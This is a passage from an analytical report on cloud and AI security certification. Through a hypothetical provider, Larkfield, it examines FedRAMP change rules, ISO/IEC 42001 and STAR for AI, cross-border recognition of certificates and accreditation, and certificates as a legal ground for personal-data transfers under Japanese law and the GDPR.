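The SOC 2 report covers a period that ended before the cluster existed. Providers often fill the gap between two reports with a bridge letter, which BSA, a software industry group, describes as a statement that the controls have not changed materially since the last report. The provider writes the letter, and the auditor does not test it. If the new building has a different entry system, Larkfield would have to disclose that. In 2022, BSA asked Japan to accept similar letters for ISMAP because a gap in the fixed audit cycle could temporarily remove a service from the list.

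Under FedRAMP, the cluster matters only if it handles federal data or could affect them. If the AI developer has it to itself, on a separate network with separate administrators, it is probably outside the assessment altogether. If the agency can rent machines there, FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts the change into one of three categories:

- Adding capacity to meet ordinary swings in demand is a routine change, and Larkfield should not send a formal notice.
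- An adaptive change is less regular but does not add significant new risk. Larkfield must notify its agency customers within ten business days of finishing.
- A transformative change alters the risk of the service, for example by replacing the software that manages all the machines. Larkfield must give notice thirty business days before it starts, and again ten business days before.

Opening a first GPU building is not routine for Larkfield, because the routine category covers changes a provider makes regularly. A much larger provider that opens one every month might reasonably classify it as routine. Larkfield makes the classification itself and keeps a record that FedRAMP can ask to see. Under the older process, providers had to request approval for significant changes. FedRAMP (2026) argued that switching to notices would reduce the burden on agencies and give the government new capabilities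 without undue delay. The drawback is that agencies sometimes learn of a change only after it has happened.

Even a fresh audit of the cluster would cover only the properties that the requirements name. For example, the consultancy TIMEWELL concluded that clearing Japanese government procurement through the ISMAP list does not show that a service stores its data in Japan. TIMEWELL searched the 45 pages of ISMAP's control standard and did not find the word for Japan.

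A management-system audit also "is not a legal compliance audit", according to IAS, although auditors do consider whether the system helps the company meet its legal duties. Larkfield could pass and still be breaking a privacy law that its auditors never examined in detail.

### What an AI management certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 applies the management-system approach to AI. It requires an organisation to set AI policies, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, and keep improving how it manages them. An organisation can hold the certificate whether it develops AI or only uses it. Larkfield's certificate might cover only a chatbot that answers billing questions, and would then not apply to the model that its largest customer trains at Columbus.

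Suppose instead that the AI developer holds the certificate and that the scope includes the new model. The certificate would show that auditors found the developer's system for managing AI risk adequate, but not that the model is safe, because auditors judge the developer against the standard and its own documented processes. The standard sets no limits on what a model may do, so the developer largely decides how much risk is acceptable. Two developers could run the same test of whether their models help with cyberattacks, get the same alarming result, and make different decisions about release. Both could keep their certificates if each followed a proper process.

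ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for assessors of AI management systems, requires an assessor to have insurance for damage it might cause. The insurance concerns breaches of an organisation's duties under ISO/IEC 42001, and the text that NABCB reproduces states that "this is not product liability".

The certificate is still some evidence of safety. The audit team must be able to trace signs of serious harm to the part of the management system that failed, and a developer with clear responsibilities is more likely to act on a bad test result. But a customer that wants to know how the model behaves needs results from testing it.

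The Cloud Security Alliance offers a more detailed programme. Its public STAR registry began with cloud security and has two main levels. At Level 1, a provider answers a questionnaire about its own controls. At Level 2, the Alliance explains, an outside firm checks them, either as part of a SOC 2 report or together with an ISO/IEC 27001 audit. The AI version, STAR for AI, uses the AI Controls Matrix, which contains 243 control objectives in 18 domains, according to the assessment firm Coalfire.

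The Cloud Security Alliance announced Level 2 of STAR for AI in November 2025, with Microsoft and Zendesk as its first holders (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). At that point, a company needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a completed questionnaire that had passed an automated check. An accredited assessor had therefore examined the company's management system, but only software had checked its answers about the additional controls. The Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* describes this as an initial version.

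Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification*, published in March 2026, assessors examine the additional controls as part of an ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001 audit. This is better evidence than a graded questionnaire, so a buyer who sees "Level 2" should ask which of the two a company has. According to the Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, ISO/IEC 42001 demonstrates that the management system exists, and the matrix adds AI and cloud security controls. An assessor can use these controls to confirm that a developer restricts access to its model, which is useful but doesn't show what the model will do for someone who has access.

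### Continuous evidence instead of yearly audits

The GPU cluster went unexamined for months because auditors visit rarely and cloud systems change all the time. After taking part in the FedRAMP 20x pilot, Teuscher (2025) argued in *Automating the RMF* that manual, point-in-time assessment had struggled to keep pace with cloud development. The proposed remedy is to automate checks, which is possible because many controls are settings that software can read. A program can check daily whether every disk is encrypted, while an auditor looks at a few disks once a year. If the provider publishes the results in a standard machine-readable format, its customers can also compare them automatically and find out about a failure much sooner.

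FedRAMP has built much of this into 20x. Providers report against Key Security Indicators, short statements of outcomes such as the secure management of user accounts. FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) puts the number of indicators at 46, down from 60, but notes that more than 150 other rules also apply. Providers must share key information in a machine-readable format, and FedRAMP expects them to update their certification packages as changes occur. It recommends that they check their machines at least monthly, even in Class A. In its review of the pilot's second phase, FedRAMP reported that providers could build automated checks into their existing tools.

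However, software cannot check everything. It can read a door log, but it cannot detect whether a guard let a stranger follow an employee inside. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the pilot required automated checks for at least 70% of the indicators. Providers could use documented processes for the rest. Another risk is that providers will concentrate on whatever is easiest to measure.

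A more serious objection is that the provider runs the checks on itself. If Larkfield's inventory omits the GPU cluster, its software could report every month that all known machines are secure without ever checking the cluster. For this reason, FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires an independent assessment of Class C services at least once a year, covering all the indicators. Assessors must examine the technical measures themselves, such as the underlying code, and not only documents or screenshots. The yearly audit therefore remains under 20x, but more of it concerns whether the automated evidence is reliable.

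The Cloud Security Alliance's Valid-AI-ted service uses AI to grade Level 1 questionnaires about cloud security. SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance brings AI-assisted auditing to cloud computing* reports that members can submit an unlimited number of times and others can resubmit up to ten times. Because the software reads only what the provider has written, a passing grade after resubmission does not show whether the provider used the feedback to fix its controls or may have just learned to write better answers.

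Providers' results can also be hard to compare. If each provider designs its own tests, two green results for the same indicator may not mean the same thing. FedRAMP praised the pilot for letting each provider demonstrate its security in its own way, but it also found that consistent file formats made reviews faster. Small providers may find the tools expensive to build, although they might save money later by preparing fewer documents by hand.

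The evidence for 20x comes largely from FedRAMP and companies in the pilot. It supports the claim that automated assessment is workable and can speed up reviews, but not yet that agencies suffer fewer breaches. FedRAMP has not yet opened 20x to Class D, its highest security class. FedScoop reported in June 2026 that a pilot for that class would begin between October 2026 and March 2027.

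## What it means for one country to recognise another's certificate

Larkfield has a German C5 report, and its customers in Osaka want assurance on many of the same points. Whether the report saves Larkfield any work there depends on what the Japanese side accepts. "Recognition" can mean accepting any of at least four different things, and a country can accept one without the others.

### Assessors, test results, certificates and rules

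Suppose a German firm assesses Larkfield's storage service, including the machines in Osaka, and a Japanese ministry has to decide whether and how to use the assessment.

The ministry could recognise the assessor's competence. It would accept that the German firm is qualified and let it carry out the Japanese assessment, testing the service against requirements that Japan still writes.

The ministry could recognise test results. If the firm found that all 60 disks in a sample were encrypted, the ministry would not ask anyone to repeat the test. Japanese officials would still decide whether the encryption is strong enough and the sample large enough. But they would depend on a particular test done for somebody else's purposes, as well as on the firm's general ability.

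The ministry could recognise the certificate itself, meaning the conclusion that the service met a set of requirements. It would then also accept the firm's judgement about which tests to run and which faults to tolerate, possibly without seeing any of the results.

Finally, it could recognise the rules as equivalent, meaning that different requirements achieve the same level of protection. A service that met the German requirements would then need no Japanese assessment. The ministry would have to trust the authority that writes the German rules, including its future revisions. After BSI's new edition of C5, for example, Japan would have to review any finding based on the old one.

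Each step takes a decision away from the accepting country and therefore requires more trust. However, a country could find foreign rules equivalent and still insist that its own assessors check compliance, trusting the foreign rule-writer but not the foreign assessor. A provider gains little from this kind of equivalence because it still has to pay for a second audit.

### One-way and two-way acceptance

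Under unilateral acceptance, one jurisdiction accepts another's certificates without asking for the same in return. Great Britain does this for many manufactured goods. A product with the EU's CE marking can be sold there, but the EU does not accept the British UKCA marking. Unilateral acceptance is quick because it needs no negotiation, and the accepting country can end it alone, but it does not help that country's own exporters.

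Under mutual recognition, two or more jurisdictions agree, often by treaty, to accept each other's certificates, test results or assessors. The EU-Japan mutual recognition agreement has been in force since 2002 and covers a few sectors, including electrical products and telecommunications equipment. For an electrical product, a European assessor approved by both sides can test against the Japanese requirements, and Japan accepts the result. Japan doesn't have to decide whether European product rules are as good as its own, because the assessor applies the Japanese ones. The agreement does not cover cloud services, so Larkfield cannot use it.

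Private buyers such as the Japanese insurer don't need a treaty to accept a foreign certificate. The insurer can accept any certificate it likes, unless a law or its regulator restricts its choice, but it has difficulty judging whether a foreign assessor is competent.

### The accreditation bodies' arrangement

A multilateral accreditation arrangement addresses the insurer's difficulty. Under it, accreditation bodies in many countries evaluate one another and agree to treat each other's decisions about assessors as equivalent to their own.

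Until 2026 there were two worldwide arrangements. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran one for testing, calibration and inspection, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran one that included the certification of management systems and products (Global ACI, *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations*, 2026). The two organisations agreed in 2019 to form a single body, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, which replaced them on 1 January 2026 (Global ACI, *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation*, 2026). It adopted the short name Global ACI in April and has members from 142 countries (*Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI*, a news item from UKAS, the British accreditation body).

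Before an accreditation body can join the arrangement, its peers in a regional network evaluate it against ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies. In the Asia-Pacific network, APAC, a team of peers repeats the evaluation at least every four years.

An accreditation body is recognised only for the kinds of accreditation that its peers have evaluated. The Lithuanian agency's signature sheet in Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Multilateral Recognition Arrangement* shows recognition for testing from January 2018 and for management-system certification from July 2019. IAJapan's *Global ACI MRA* lists calibration, testing, reference materials and product certification for the Japanese body, but not management systems. For the ISO/IEC 27001 certificate to be recognised, Larkfield's assessor needs accreditation from a signatory whose recognition covers management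 systems.

Suppose the assessor is German and has this accreditation. Any Japanese signatory with the same scope has agreed to treat the German accreditation as equivalent to its own. The insurer therefore has about as much reason to trust this assessor as one accredited in Japan, although it still has to read the scope of the certificate.

The signatories to Global ACI's mutual recognition arrangement are accreditation bodies, which cannot commit governments or buyers. They promise to recognise other signatories' accreditation as equivalent "except when prohibited by regulation or law", according to slides from JAC, a council of Japanese accreditation bodies (*グローバル認定協力機構（Global ACI）の多角的承認取決め（MRA）と移行スケジュール*, 2026). A ministry that wants a locally approved assessor can still require one. EA, the European accreditation network, advertises that mutual recognition makes it unnecessary to re-certify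 services in each country where they are sold, but this is true only where the importing country's rules allow it. Global ACI therefore asks regulators to write the arrangement into their own rules and offers a model clause requiring certificates to come from bodies that a signatory has accredited "for the relevant standard and scope".

The merger has also made it harder to check a certificate by its mark. Certificates can carry an optional mark showing that the accreditation falls under the arrangement, and the old IAF and ILAC marks stay in use until about January 2029. In June 2026, JAC reported that Global ACI had paused the change to a new mark because trademark registration takes much longer in some countries than in others. The insurer should therefore not reject a certificate for having an old mark or none, and should look up the accreditation body on Global ACI's list of signatories.

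### A shared scheme with a ceiling

In a shared scheme, several jurisdictions use the same requirements and assessment method, and accept the resulting certificates. One example is the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules, which cover the handling of personal data. An older example is the Common Criteria, a set of requirements and evaluation methods for the security of IT products such as firewalls and operating systems. Laboratories test the products, and a national authority issues the certificate.

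Countries that use the Common Criteria accept each other's certificates under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which had 36 participants by August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Some participants issue certificates, and the rest, called certificate-consuming participants, only accept them. There were 18 issuing schemes in March 2023.

In 2019 the United Kingdom stopped issuing certificates but continued to recognise those issued by other countries. Its cyber security agency had decided that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant, and that few British developers or buyers wanted certificates. New Zealand made the same change two years later. Both countries now accept certificates from Germany, for example, without issuing any of their own. This differs from unilateral acceptance because the United Kingdom remains in a common arrangement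 and still helps to write requirements for products it cares about.

The arrangement limits how much participants have to accept. The Common Criteria grade the depth of an evaluation from Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) 1 to EAL 7. At higher levels the laboratory examines the product more thoroughly, for example by checking more of the design, but the product is not necessarily more secure. According to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, the version in force since September 2014 extends recognition only up to EAL 2, or to evaluations against a collaborative protection profile, which is a jointly written set of requirements for one type of product. If a German laboratory evaluates a firewall to EAL 4 without such a profile, Japan has to recognise the result only up to EAL 2.

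The ceiling fits the idea that deeper recognition needs more trust. Two competent laboratories will do much the same work in a shallow evaluation, but a deep one depends more on the testers' skill at finding weaknesses, which a foreign authority can't easily judge from a certificate. A profile reduces this problem by specifying what the laboratory must test. A smaller group of European countries, which knew each other's laboratories better, agreed to recognise higher levels among themselves.

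Recognition also weakens as a certificate ages. Since June 2019, certificates have moved to an archive list after five years, because a product that resisted the attacks known when it was certified may not resist newer ones.

Larkfield could use Common Criteria certificates for the firewalls in its data centres, but not for its service, because the scheme evaluates products. A technical community has published guidance on evaluations in the cloud, most recently in March 2025, but evaluating a product that runs on Larkfield's machines does little to show how Larkfield's staff manage their passwords.

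### Control mapping

Control mapping means comparing two sets of requirements line by line to find where they overlap. Countries can use it with or without an agreement. Singapore has its own cloud security standard, Multi-Tier Cloud Security, with three levels for data of increasing sensitivity. Its government published comparisons with ISO/IEC 27001 so that a provider with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate could see what else it needed for the Singaporean one, and auditors could concentrate on the additional requirements.

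Suppose Larkfield wanted to sell in Singapore, and a mapping had 100 lines. ISO/IEC 27001 might have an equally demanding requirement for 65 of them, a similar but looser one for 20, and none for 15. The auditors could then spend most of their time on the other 35 lines.

The auditors could not ignore the other 65 controls, because a mapping compares only requirements, and Larkfield may have left out some of the standard's controls. They need Larkfield's Statement of Applicability to see which of the 65 it applies, and the scope of the certificate to see where it applies them.

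Mappings also work better in one direction. If one standard requires "timely" removal of old passwords and another requires it within 24 hours, a provider that meets the 24-hour rule very probably meets the "timely" one, but a provider that meets the "timely" rule might take longer than 24 hours. Saying that two standards "map to each other" can hide this difference.

### Trade law treats servers and cloud services differently

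World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements have separate rules on recognition for goods and services. For goods, Article 6 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to accept the results of other members' assessments "whenever possible", even if the procedures differ from their own. The importing country must be satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. The article mentions accreditation as one way to verify an assessor's competence and encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition agreements.

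Article VII of the General Agreement on Trade in Services covers recognition for services. It allows a member to recognise certifications that another country has granted to service suppliers, either by agreement or on its own, but does not generally require it to. A member that recognises one country's certifications must give other interested members an adequate opportunity to negotiate comparable recognition or to show that their own certifications deserve the same treatment. It also may not use recognition to discriminate between countries.

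Cloud computing is a service, so Article VII applies. Article 6 covers the safety tests on servers that Larkfield ships to Osaka, and Japan has to accept foreign results where it can. If Larkfield rents out the same servers instead, Japan may ignore every foreign certificate about the service, as long as it is even-handed. The wording of Article VII also fits some of Larkfield's documents poorly, because it concerns the certification of suppliers, while a C5 report describes a particular service.

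The goods agreement also leaves out the specifications that governments write for their own purchases, and the services agreement exempts government procurement from several of its main obligations. Larkfield needs FedRAMP and ISMAP mainly to sell to governments, so trade law helps it least with the approvals that give it the most trouble. A country can still choose to recognise foreign cloud certificates, but its reason for doing so will have to come from outside WTO law.

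### International recognition in the EU's Cybersecurity Act

The EU's current Cybersecurity Act, adopted in 2019, created a framework for European certification schemes. Each scheme can set conditions for mutual recognition with countries outside the EU. The first scheme, EUCC, certifies IT products and builds on the Common Criteria. A non-EU country that wants the EU to recognise its EUCC certificates must conclude an agreement with the EU. Among other things, it must have an independent public authority that supervises certification and an independent accreditation body. Its assessors would apply the EU's own scheme, so nobody has to decide whether different rules are equally good.

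On 20 January 2026, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) put forward a replacement, the Cybersecurity Act 2. One reason the Commission gives is the "stalled implementation" of the certification framework. The planned cloud scheme, EUCS, has stalled, so Larkfield still has no European cloud certificate to apply for. The new Act would allow twelve months by default to develop a scheme.

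The proposal also provides for international recognition of European certificates "based on the equivalence principle", according to *Cybersecurity Act 2*, the European Parliament's summary of the bill. Equivalence ordinarily means that rules can differ as long as they give the same level of protection, so recognition on this basis would require more trust than EUCC does. The summary does not set out the conditions for equivalence or name who would decide whether they are met, and the provision's value will depend on those details. A technical agency might compare controls, while ministers would probably also consider relations with the country concerned.

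Whatever the conditions, the EU cannot oblige Japan to accept a European certificate. It can only offer terms that Japan may find attractive. The provision also would not help Larkfield's current German report, because C5 is a national set of criteria, not a European scheme. Under the ordinary legislative procedure, the bill becomes law only if both the Parliament and the Council of member states adopt it, and either can change the recognition articles first.

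### An attempt to count

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, has tried to measure how far countries have progressed on recognition for AI. Its *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators. The contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud and Huawei, which are compute providers themselves.

One indicator combines mutual recognition of certification, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement. Researchers looked for evidence of six things:

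- The national accreditation body has signed an IAF or ILAC arrangement.
- The country has a regulatory cooperation agreement or joint statement on AI with another country.
- Some mechanism accepts cross-border complaints about AI.
- Since 2024, the country has taken part in a joint investigation or similar cooperation on AI.
- Since 2024, a court or authority has issued a decision about a foreign AI provider.
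- Cross-border AI services have to go through a compliance review or market-access procedure.

They then placed each country in one of five tiers (S, A, B, C and D, from highest to lowest). Fewer than 30% of the countries, so at most seven, reached S or A, which the report treats as having "relatively stable arrangements".

The indicator mostly measures enforcement, so this result does not show that few countries recognise each other's certificates. Tier A requires a joint investigation and a decision about a foreign provider, plus either a complaints mechanism or a market-access procedure. A country can therefore reach it without recognising any foreign certificate. The accreditation signature counts only towards tier S, which requires all six criteria. A country that had signed the accreditation arrangement and several cooperation agreements, but met none of the other four criteria, would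 be in tier D.

The signature is also weak evidence that an accreditation body has experience with AI. Accreditation bodies sign for particular scopes, so one that has signed only for laboratory testing would satisfy the criterion even if it had never examined an assessor of AI management systems.

The method adds uncertainty because researchers relied on public sources up to 31 August 2026 and recorded a "No" wherever they found no evidence. Countries publish different amounts, and authorities often keep joint investigations confidential, so the count of arrangements is more likely to be too low than too high. The World Internet Conference warns against treating the sample as a ranking. For safety tests of AI models, it suggests that countries start by exchanging methods and only gradually explore mutual recognition of results.

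### The argument for recognition, tested on Larkfield's papers

Larkfield would like Japan to accept its C5 report in place of an ISMAP assessment, and Germany to accept its ISMAP registration in place of a C5 report. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Both countries want protection against the same risk.
2. Their assessors are comparably competent and strict.
3. Each country learns promptly about failures that come to light in the other.
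4. Providers cannot gain by choosing the easiest assessor.

If all four hold, one assessment tells both countries nearly everything that two would, and the second is mostly wasted money.

Recognition assumes that both governments face the same risk. This is true of stolen disks and former employees with working passwords, which are threats in Japan as much as in Germany. It is not true of risks that depend on which government is assessing them. If a German court orders Larkfield to hand over files, the German ministry faces an order from its own legal system, but the Japanese ministry faces access by a foreign state, so the same fact in the C5 report would reassure the first and alarm the second. The German ministry must also consider what an American court could demand from Larkfield's parent company, and it can't settle that by looking at the ISMAP register. The EU's proposed Cloud and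 AI Development Act makes separate exceptions for third countries on such questions of control.

**Comparable assessors.** The accreditation arrangement helps with Larkfield's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate but not with C5 or ISMAP, whose auditors do not depend on it. Some of the audit firms may belong to the same international accountancy networks, which would suggest similar training but not establish that they are equally strict. The trouble EY reports with first ISMAP assessments is weak evidence of a real difference, given EY's commercial interest.

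Larkfield already undergoes both assessments, so the two governments could test this premise by comparing what the two firms found on the same controls over the same months. If one firm reported twelve problems and the other reported three, the governments would have reason to investigate before accepting each other's reports. Twenty or thirty such comparisons, across several providers, would be better evidence than any mapping of the two documents.

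**Shared information on failures.** Suppose that in May a former administrator in Osaka uses an old password to copy files, and the Japanese authorities find out and demand a correction. The German ministry, whose C5 report covers a period that ended in March, may hear nothing until the next report arrives, unless Larkfield's contract requires a warning. Likewise, Japanese officials might never see a qualified opinion in a confidential C5 report. The premise of shared information is therefore doubtful at present, but it is the easiest one to fix, because the two authorities could agree to notify each other when a service loses its standing or an assessor makes a serious mistake.

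Recognising another country's certificate assumes that assessors won't compete by being lenient. At present, a provider gains little in Japan by hiring a lenient German auditor. If Japan accepted Germany's C5 reports, one lenient audit would open both markets, and other auditors would feel pressure to lower their standards too. Because recognition itself can create this pressure, auditors' good behaviour before an agreement is poor evidence of how they will behave afterwards. EU law limits competition between accreditation bodies by allowing each member state only one, but providers can still choose among the assessors that body accredits. Japan could protect itself by keeping the right to refuse reports from a particular audit firm and by re-testing a few recognised services each year without announcing which.

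Even if all four premises were true, a second assessment would have some value, because competent assessors miss things. Suppose two assessors work independently and each has a one-in-five chance of missing a given serious fault. The chance that both miss it is one in 25. Recognition leaves only one assessment, which raises the chance to one in five. The real difference is smaller, because both assessors read the same door logs and interview the same staff. Even so, the argument for recognition also depends on the premise that the money and staff time saved would do more good elsewhere. Larkfield could make that case more convincingly if it offered to spend some of the savings on faster repairs.

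For these two papers, the premises better support recognising test results on shared controls than recognising the whole report. The Japanese assessor could accept the German firm's evidence on disks, doors and passwords, retest a small part of it, and focus on what C5 does not cover. Larkfield would still pay for two reports, but its employees would collect the door logs only once.

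## Codes and certificates as a legal basis for sending personal data abroad

Recognition of test results would save Larkfield some work, but for personal data, recognition can determine whether a customer may lawfully use Larkfield's foreign sites at all. Many privacy laws forbid organisations to send personal data abroad without a legal ground, such as the consent of the people concerned or a contract that binds the recipient. Some of these laws also accept a certificate held by the recipient.

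A certificate that serves as the legal basis for sending data abroad does more than reassure customers. If Larkfield lost its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, the Japanese insurer would worry but could lawfully keep sending files to Columbus. If Larkfield lost a privacy certificate that was the insurer's only legal ground for sending them, the insurer would have to stop or find another ground.

### The Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules

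The main multi-country certificate of this kind, the Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR), began in Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a group of 21 economies around the Pacific. APEC's leaders endorsed the rules in 2011, and IBM became the first certified company in 2013. Only APEC economies could take part, so several of them set up a separate Global CBPR Forum in April 2022 and opened it to other governments. The forum's founding declaration, published by the U.S. Department of Commerce, calls for a certification system based on APEC's that would help "bridge different regulatory approaches".

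The Forum offers two certificates. The Global CBPR certificate is for controllers, such as the Japanese insurer. The Privacy Recognition for Processors (PRP) certificate mainly covers security and accountability to the controller. Larkfield is a processor for nearly all its customers' data, so it would normally seek the PRP certificate. It would need the Global CBPR certificate for data it controls itself, such as its customers' billing contacts.

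Both systems went live on 2 June 2025 with about 100 certified companies covering over 2,000 entities, including subsidiaries and affiliates, according to Global CBPR Forum (2025). A certificate held by Larkfield's American parent might therefore also cover the Osaka subsidiary, and a customer can check its coverage in the Forum's public directory.

A government that wants to join the Global CBPR Forum must show that its laws fit the Forum's privacy framework, and at least one of its privacy regulators must take part in the Forum's arrangement for cooperation between enforcers. According to the Forum's *Members & Associates*, the government must also either plan to use a recognised certifier and explain how its authorities could enforce the rules against certified companies, or show that its law already accepts the certificate as a valid way to transfer data. A committee reviews the application,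 and the assembly of existing members decides.

In November 2025 the Global CBPR Forum listed ten members: Australia, Canada, the Dubai International Financial Centre, Japan, South Korea, Mexico, the Philippines, Singapore, Chinese Taipei (Taiwan's name in APEC) and the United States. Bermuda, Mauritius, Nigeria and the United Kingdom were associates, which join the discussions on easier terms. Membership doesn't necessarily mean that a certificate permits transfers, because the first route to membership doesn't require a government to allow data exports on that basis.

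### Who certifies, and against what

The certifiers are called accountability agents. To become one, an applicant must show, among other things, that it has no conflicts of interest, will keep monitoring the companies it certifies, and can handle complaints and penalise breaches. The Forum took these criteria from APEC, and in April 2024 it recognised eight agents that APEC had already endorsed (Global CBPR Forum, 2024).

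By June 2026 there were nine accountability agents. The Global CBPR Forum's *Accountability Agents* lists five in the United States and one each in Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Chinese Taipei, so half of the members had no agent of their own. The American agents are private organisations, while those in Singapore and South Korea are government agencies. Only the American and Singaporean agents may issue the processor certificate, so Larkfield's Osaka subsidiary could not get one from the Japanese agent, JIPDEC, and would have to be covered by its parent's.

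The agent reviews a company's answers to a questionnaire and its supporting documents, asks for changes where the company falls short, and checks again each year. Like other certifiers, it generally earns its income from the companies it assesses. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe, one of the American agents, had skipped promised yearly checks on holders of its privacy seals more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe settled. The case concerned older seals, but they depended on the same yearly check as the Global CBPR certificate.

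The certificate for controllers has 50 requirements, which cover what a company tells people about its use of their data, how much data it collects, how it secures the data, and whether people can see and correct it. The Global CBPR Forum's *Updates to the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules System Strengthen Global Interoperability* (2026) describes a revision, announced in March 2026, that adds seven requirements and changes three. Companies will have to take more care with sensitive data and children's data, assess risks, keep records of their processing, and have procedures for telling people about a breach.

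From 1 April 2027, a company must meet the new requirements when it first certifies or next recertifies. A company that renews in March 2027 can keep a certificate under the old rules until early 2028, while one that renews in April must meet all 57 requirements. Buyers will need to check a certificate's date as well as its name. The APEC and Global requirements will no longer be identical after the changeover, so governments whose laws name the APEC certificate will need to decide whether they accept the Global one.

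The processor certificate, which fits most compute providers, still has its original requirements. The Global CBPR Forum's *Annual Report April 2024-2025* (2025) noted that members had not considered changing it, and the revision announced in March 2026 applies only to the other certificate.

Few companies signed up in the twelve years between IBM's certificate and the global launch. The Global CBPR Forum's *Annual Work Program, through April 2027* (2026) sets a non-binding goal of 50% more certified companies, which would mean about 150 in total if the Forum counts from the launch figure. Members also plan to look for ways to make certificates more valuable to companies, and the obvious way is for more laws to accept them as a legal basis for transferring data abroad.

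### Where a certificate permits a transfer

Japan and Singapore are the clearest cases among the members. Singapore requires an exporter to ensure that the recipient is under a legally enforceable duty to protect the data to a comparable standard. Its regulations treat a recipient with an APEC certificate as meeting this condition, and accept the processor version of the certificate for companies that act as processors.

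Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information generally requires a person's consent before a company provides their data to someone abroad. One exception applies if the recipient's system for protecting the data meets Japanese standards, and Japan's privacy commission accepts CBPR certification as proof that it does. The commission's guidance names the APEC system for controllers, so Larkfield should not assume that a processor certificate would be enough. As the exporter, the insurer would also have to keep checking how Larkfield was handling the files and whether any American law might interfere.

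For some of Larkfield's services, the insurer may not need a legal ground for the transfer. In the commission's view, a customer does not "provide" data to a cloud provider that has agreed not to handle it and uses access controls to keep its staff out. The rule on foreign transfers does not apply if the insurer rents a bare machine in Columbus and only the insurer's employees can read the files, but it would apply if Larkfield's engineers opened the claims database to repair it.

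United States federal law does not generally require a legal basis for sending personal data abroad, although it restricts some bulk transfers to countries such as China. American companies therefore have little need for a certificate to send data out of the country. A certificate is mostly useful to them for receiving data from places like Japan and Singapore, and as a public promise that regulators can enforce.

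### European data in Japan

Japan accepts the certificate, except for personal data from the EU. In 2019 the European Commission found that Japan protects personal data adequately, so European organisations can send data there without further safeguards. To obtain this decision, Japan adopted Supplementary Rules that apply only to data received under the decision. Japan's privacy commission enforces the rules, which bind Japanese companies.

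The German hospital group might, for example, keep a backup of its patient records at Larkfield's Osaka site. If the backup is corrupted, the Osaka subsidiary may want engineers at its American parent to open and repair the files. The parent has a CBPR certificate that Japan accepts. If the files belonged to the Japanese insurer, the certificate could be a sufficient ground for giving the engineers access.

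An international certificate is not sufficient for the hospital's files, because the Supplementary Rules leave out that ground. The subsidiary needs the patients' informed consent unless one of a few exceptions applies. One covers countries that Japan has designated as giving equivalent protection, but the United States isn't one of them. Another covers a contract or similar arrangement that binds both companies to the level of protection in the Japanese act and the Supplementary Rules together. There are also narrow exceptions for situations such as a danger to someone's life.

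The Commission explained the omission in its 2019 decision. It wrote that the APEC system's protections do not come from an arrangement that binds the exporter and the importer to each other, and that they are clearly weaker than those in Japanese law with the Supplementary Rules. The March 2026 revision gives the Forum a partial answer to the second objection, at least for controllers. It does not address the first, because a certified company still owes its duties under the certificate to its agent rather than to the Osaka subsidiary.

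The restriction stops records that could not go straight from Frankfurt to a certified company in a third country from going there through Osaka. To comply, Larkfield has to know which files in Osaka came from Europe. If it can't reliably separate them, its safest course is to sign a binding agreement between the two companies that covers everything. The certificate then no longer serves a legal purpose.

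### Codes and certificates under the GDPR

When the Commission has not found a country's protection adequate, the GDPR requires anyone exporting personal data there to use one of the safeguards in Article 46. Most exporters use standard contractual clauses, which the Commission has written and the exporter and recipient sign. Article 46(2)(e) and (f) also allow an approved code of conduct or certification, but only if the recipient makes "binding and enforceable commitments" to apply the safeguards, including those on people's rights.

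The commitments are needed because European regulators may be unable to act against a company in Ohio. If the company joins a code, the monitoring body has some power over it, but a patient in Hamburg can't enforce that body's rules in court. A contract that names patients as beneficiaries gives them rights they can enforce.

Larkfield's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and SOC 2 report do not provide a legal basis for transfers, and neither does a Global CBPR certificate, because European authorities have to approve the certification criteria under the GDPR. If a suitable certification were available, Larkfield's American parent would obtain it as the recipient and sign the commitments with the exporter. Under EDPB guidance from 2023, the exporter must confirm that the certificate is current and covers the transfer, and consider whether the law of the recipient's country would prevent the recipient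 from keeping its commitments.

A code works in much the same way, except that the Commission must first give it general validity, the optional last step in approving an ordinary code. The exporter does not have to join the code as long as the recipient has. This could save effort, since a provider could prepare one set of safeguards, have one body monitor them, and use them for thousands of customers. Approval for use inside Europe does not make a code or certification a ground for transfers, so customers who consult the EDPB's public registers need to check what each approval was for.

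Cloud providers may need such a ground even if the data stays on servers in the EU. The EDPB regards remote access from a third country as a transfer when it makes the data available to another company. It therefore counts as a transfer if an engineer at Larkfield's parent company logs in to the Frankfurt servers from Ohio and can read patient records. The Japanese commission's distinction between hosting data and handling it does not help Larkfield, because the GDPR counts storage as processing.

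### The Third Country Transfers Module

EU Cloud CoC's *Advancing Cross-Border Compliance* describes the draft Third Country Transfers Module of the EU Cloud Code of Conduct as a set of safeguards under Article 46 for cloud providers that act as processors for other businesses. The module would build on the code's existing adherence system.

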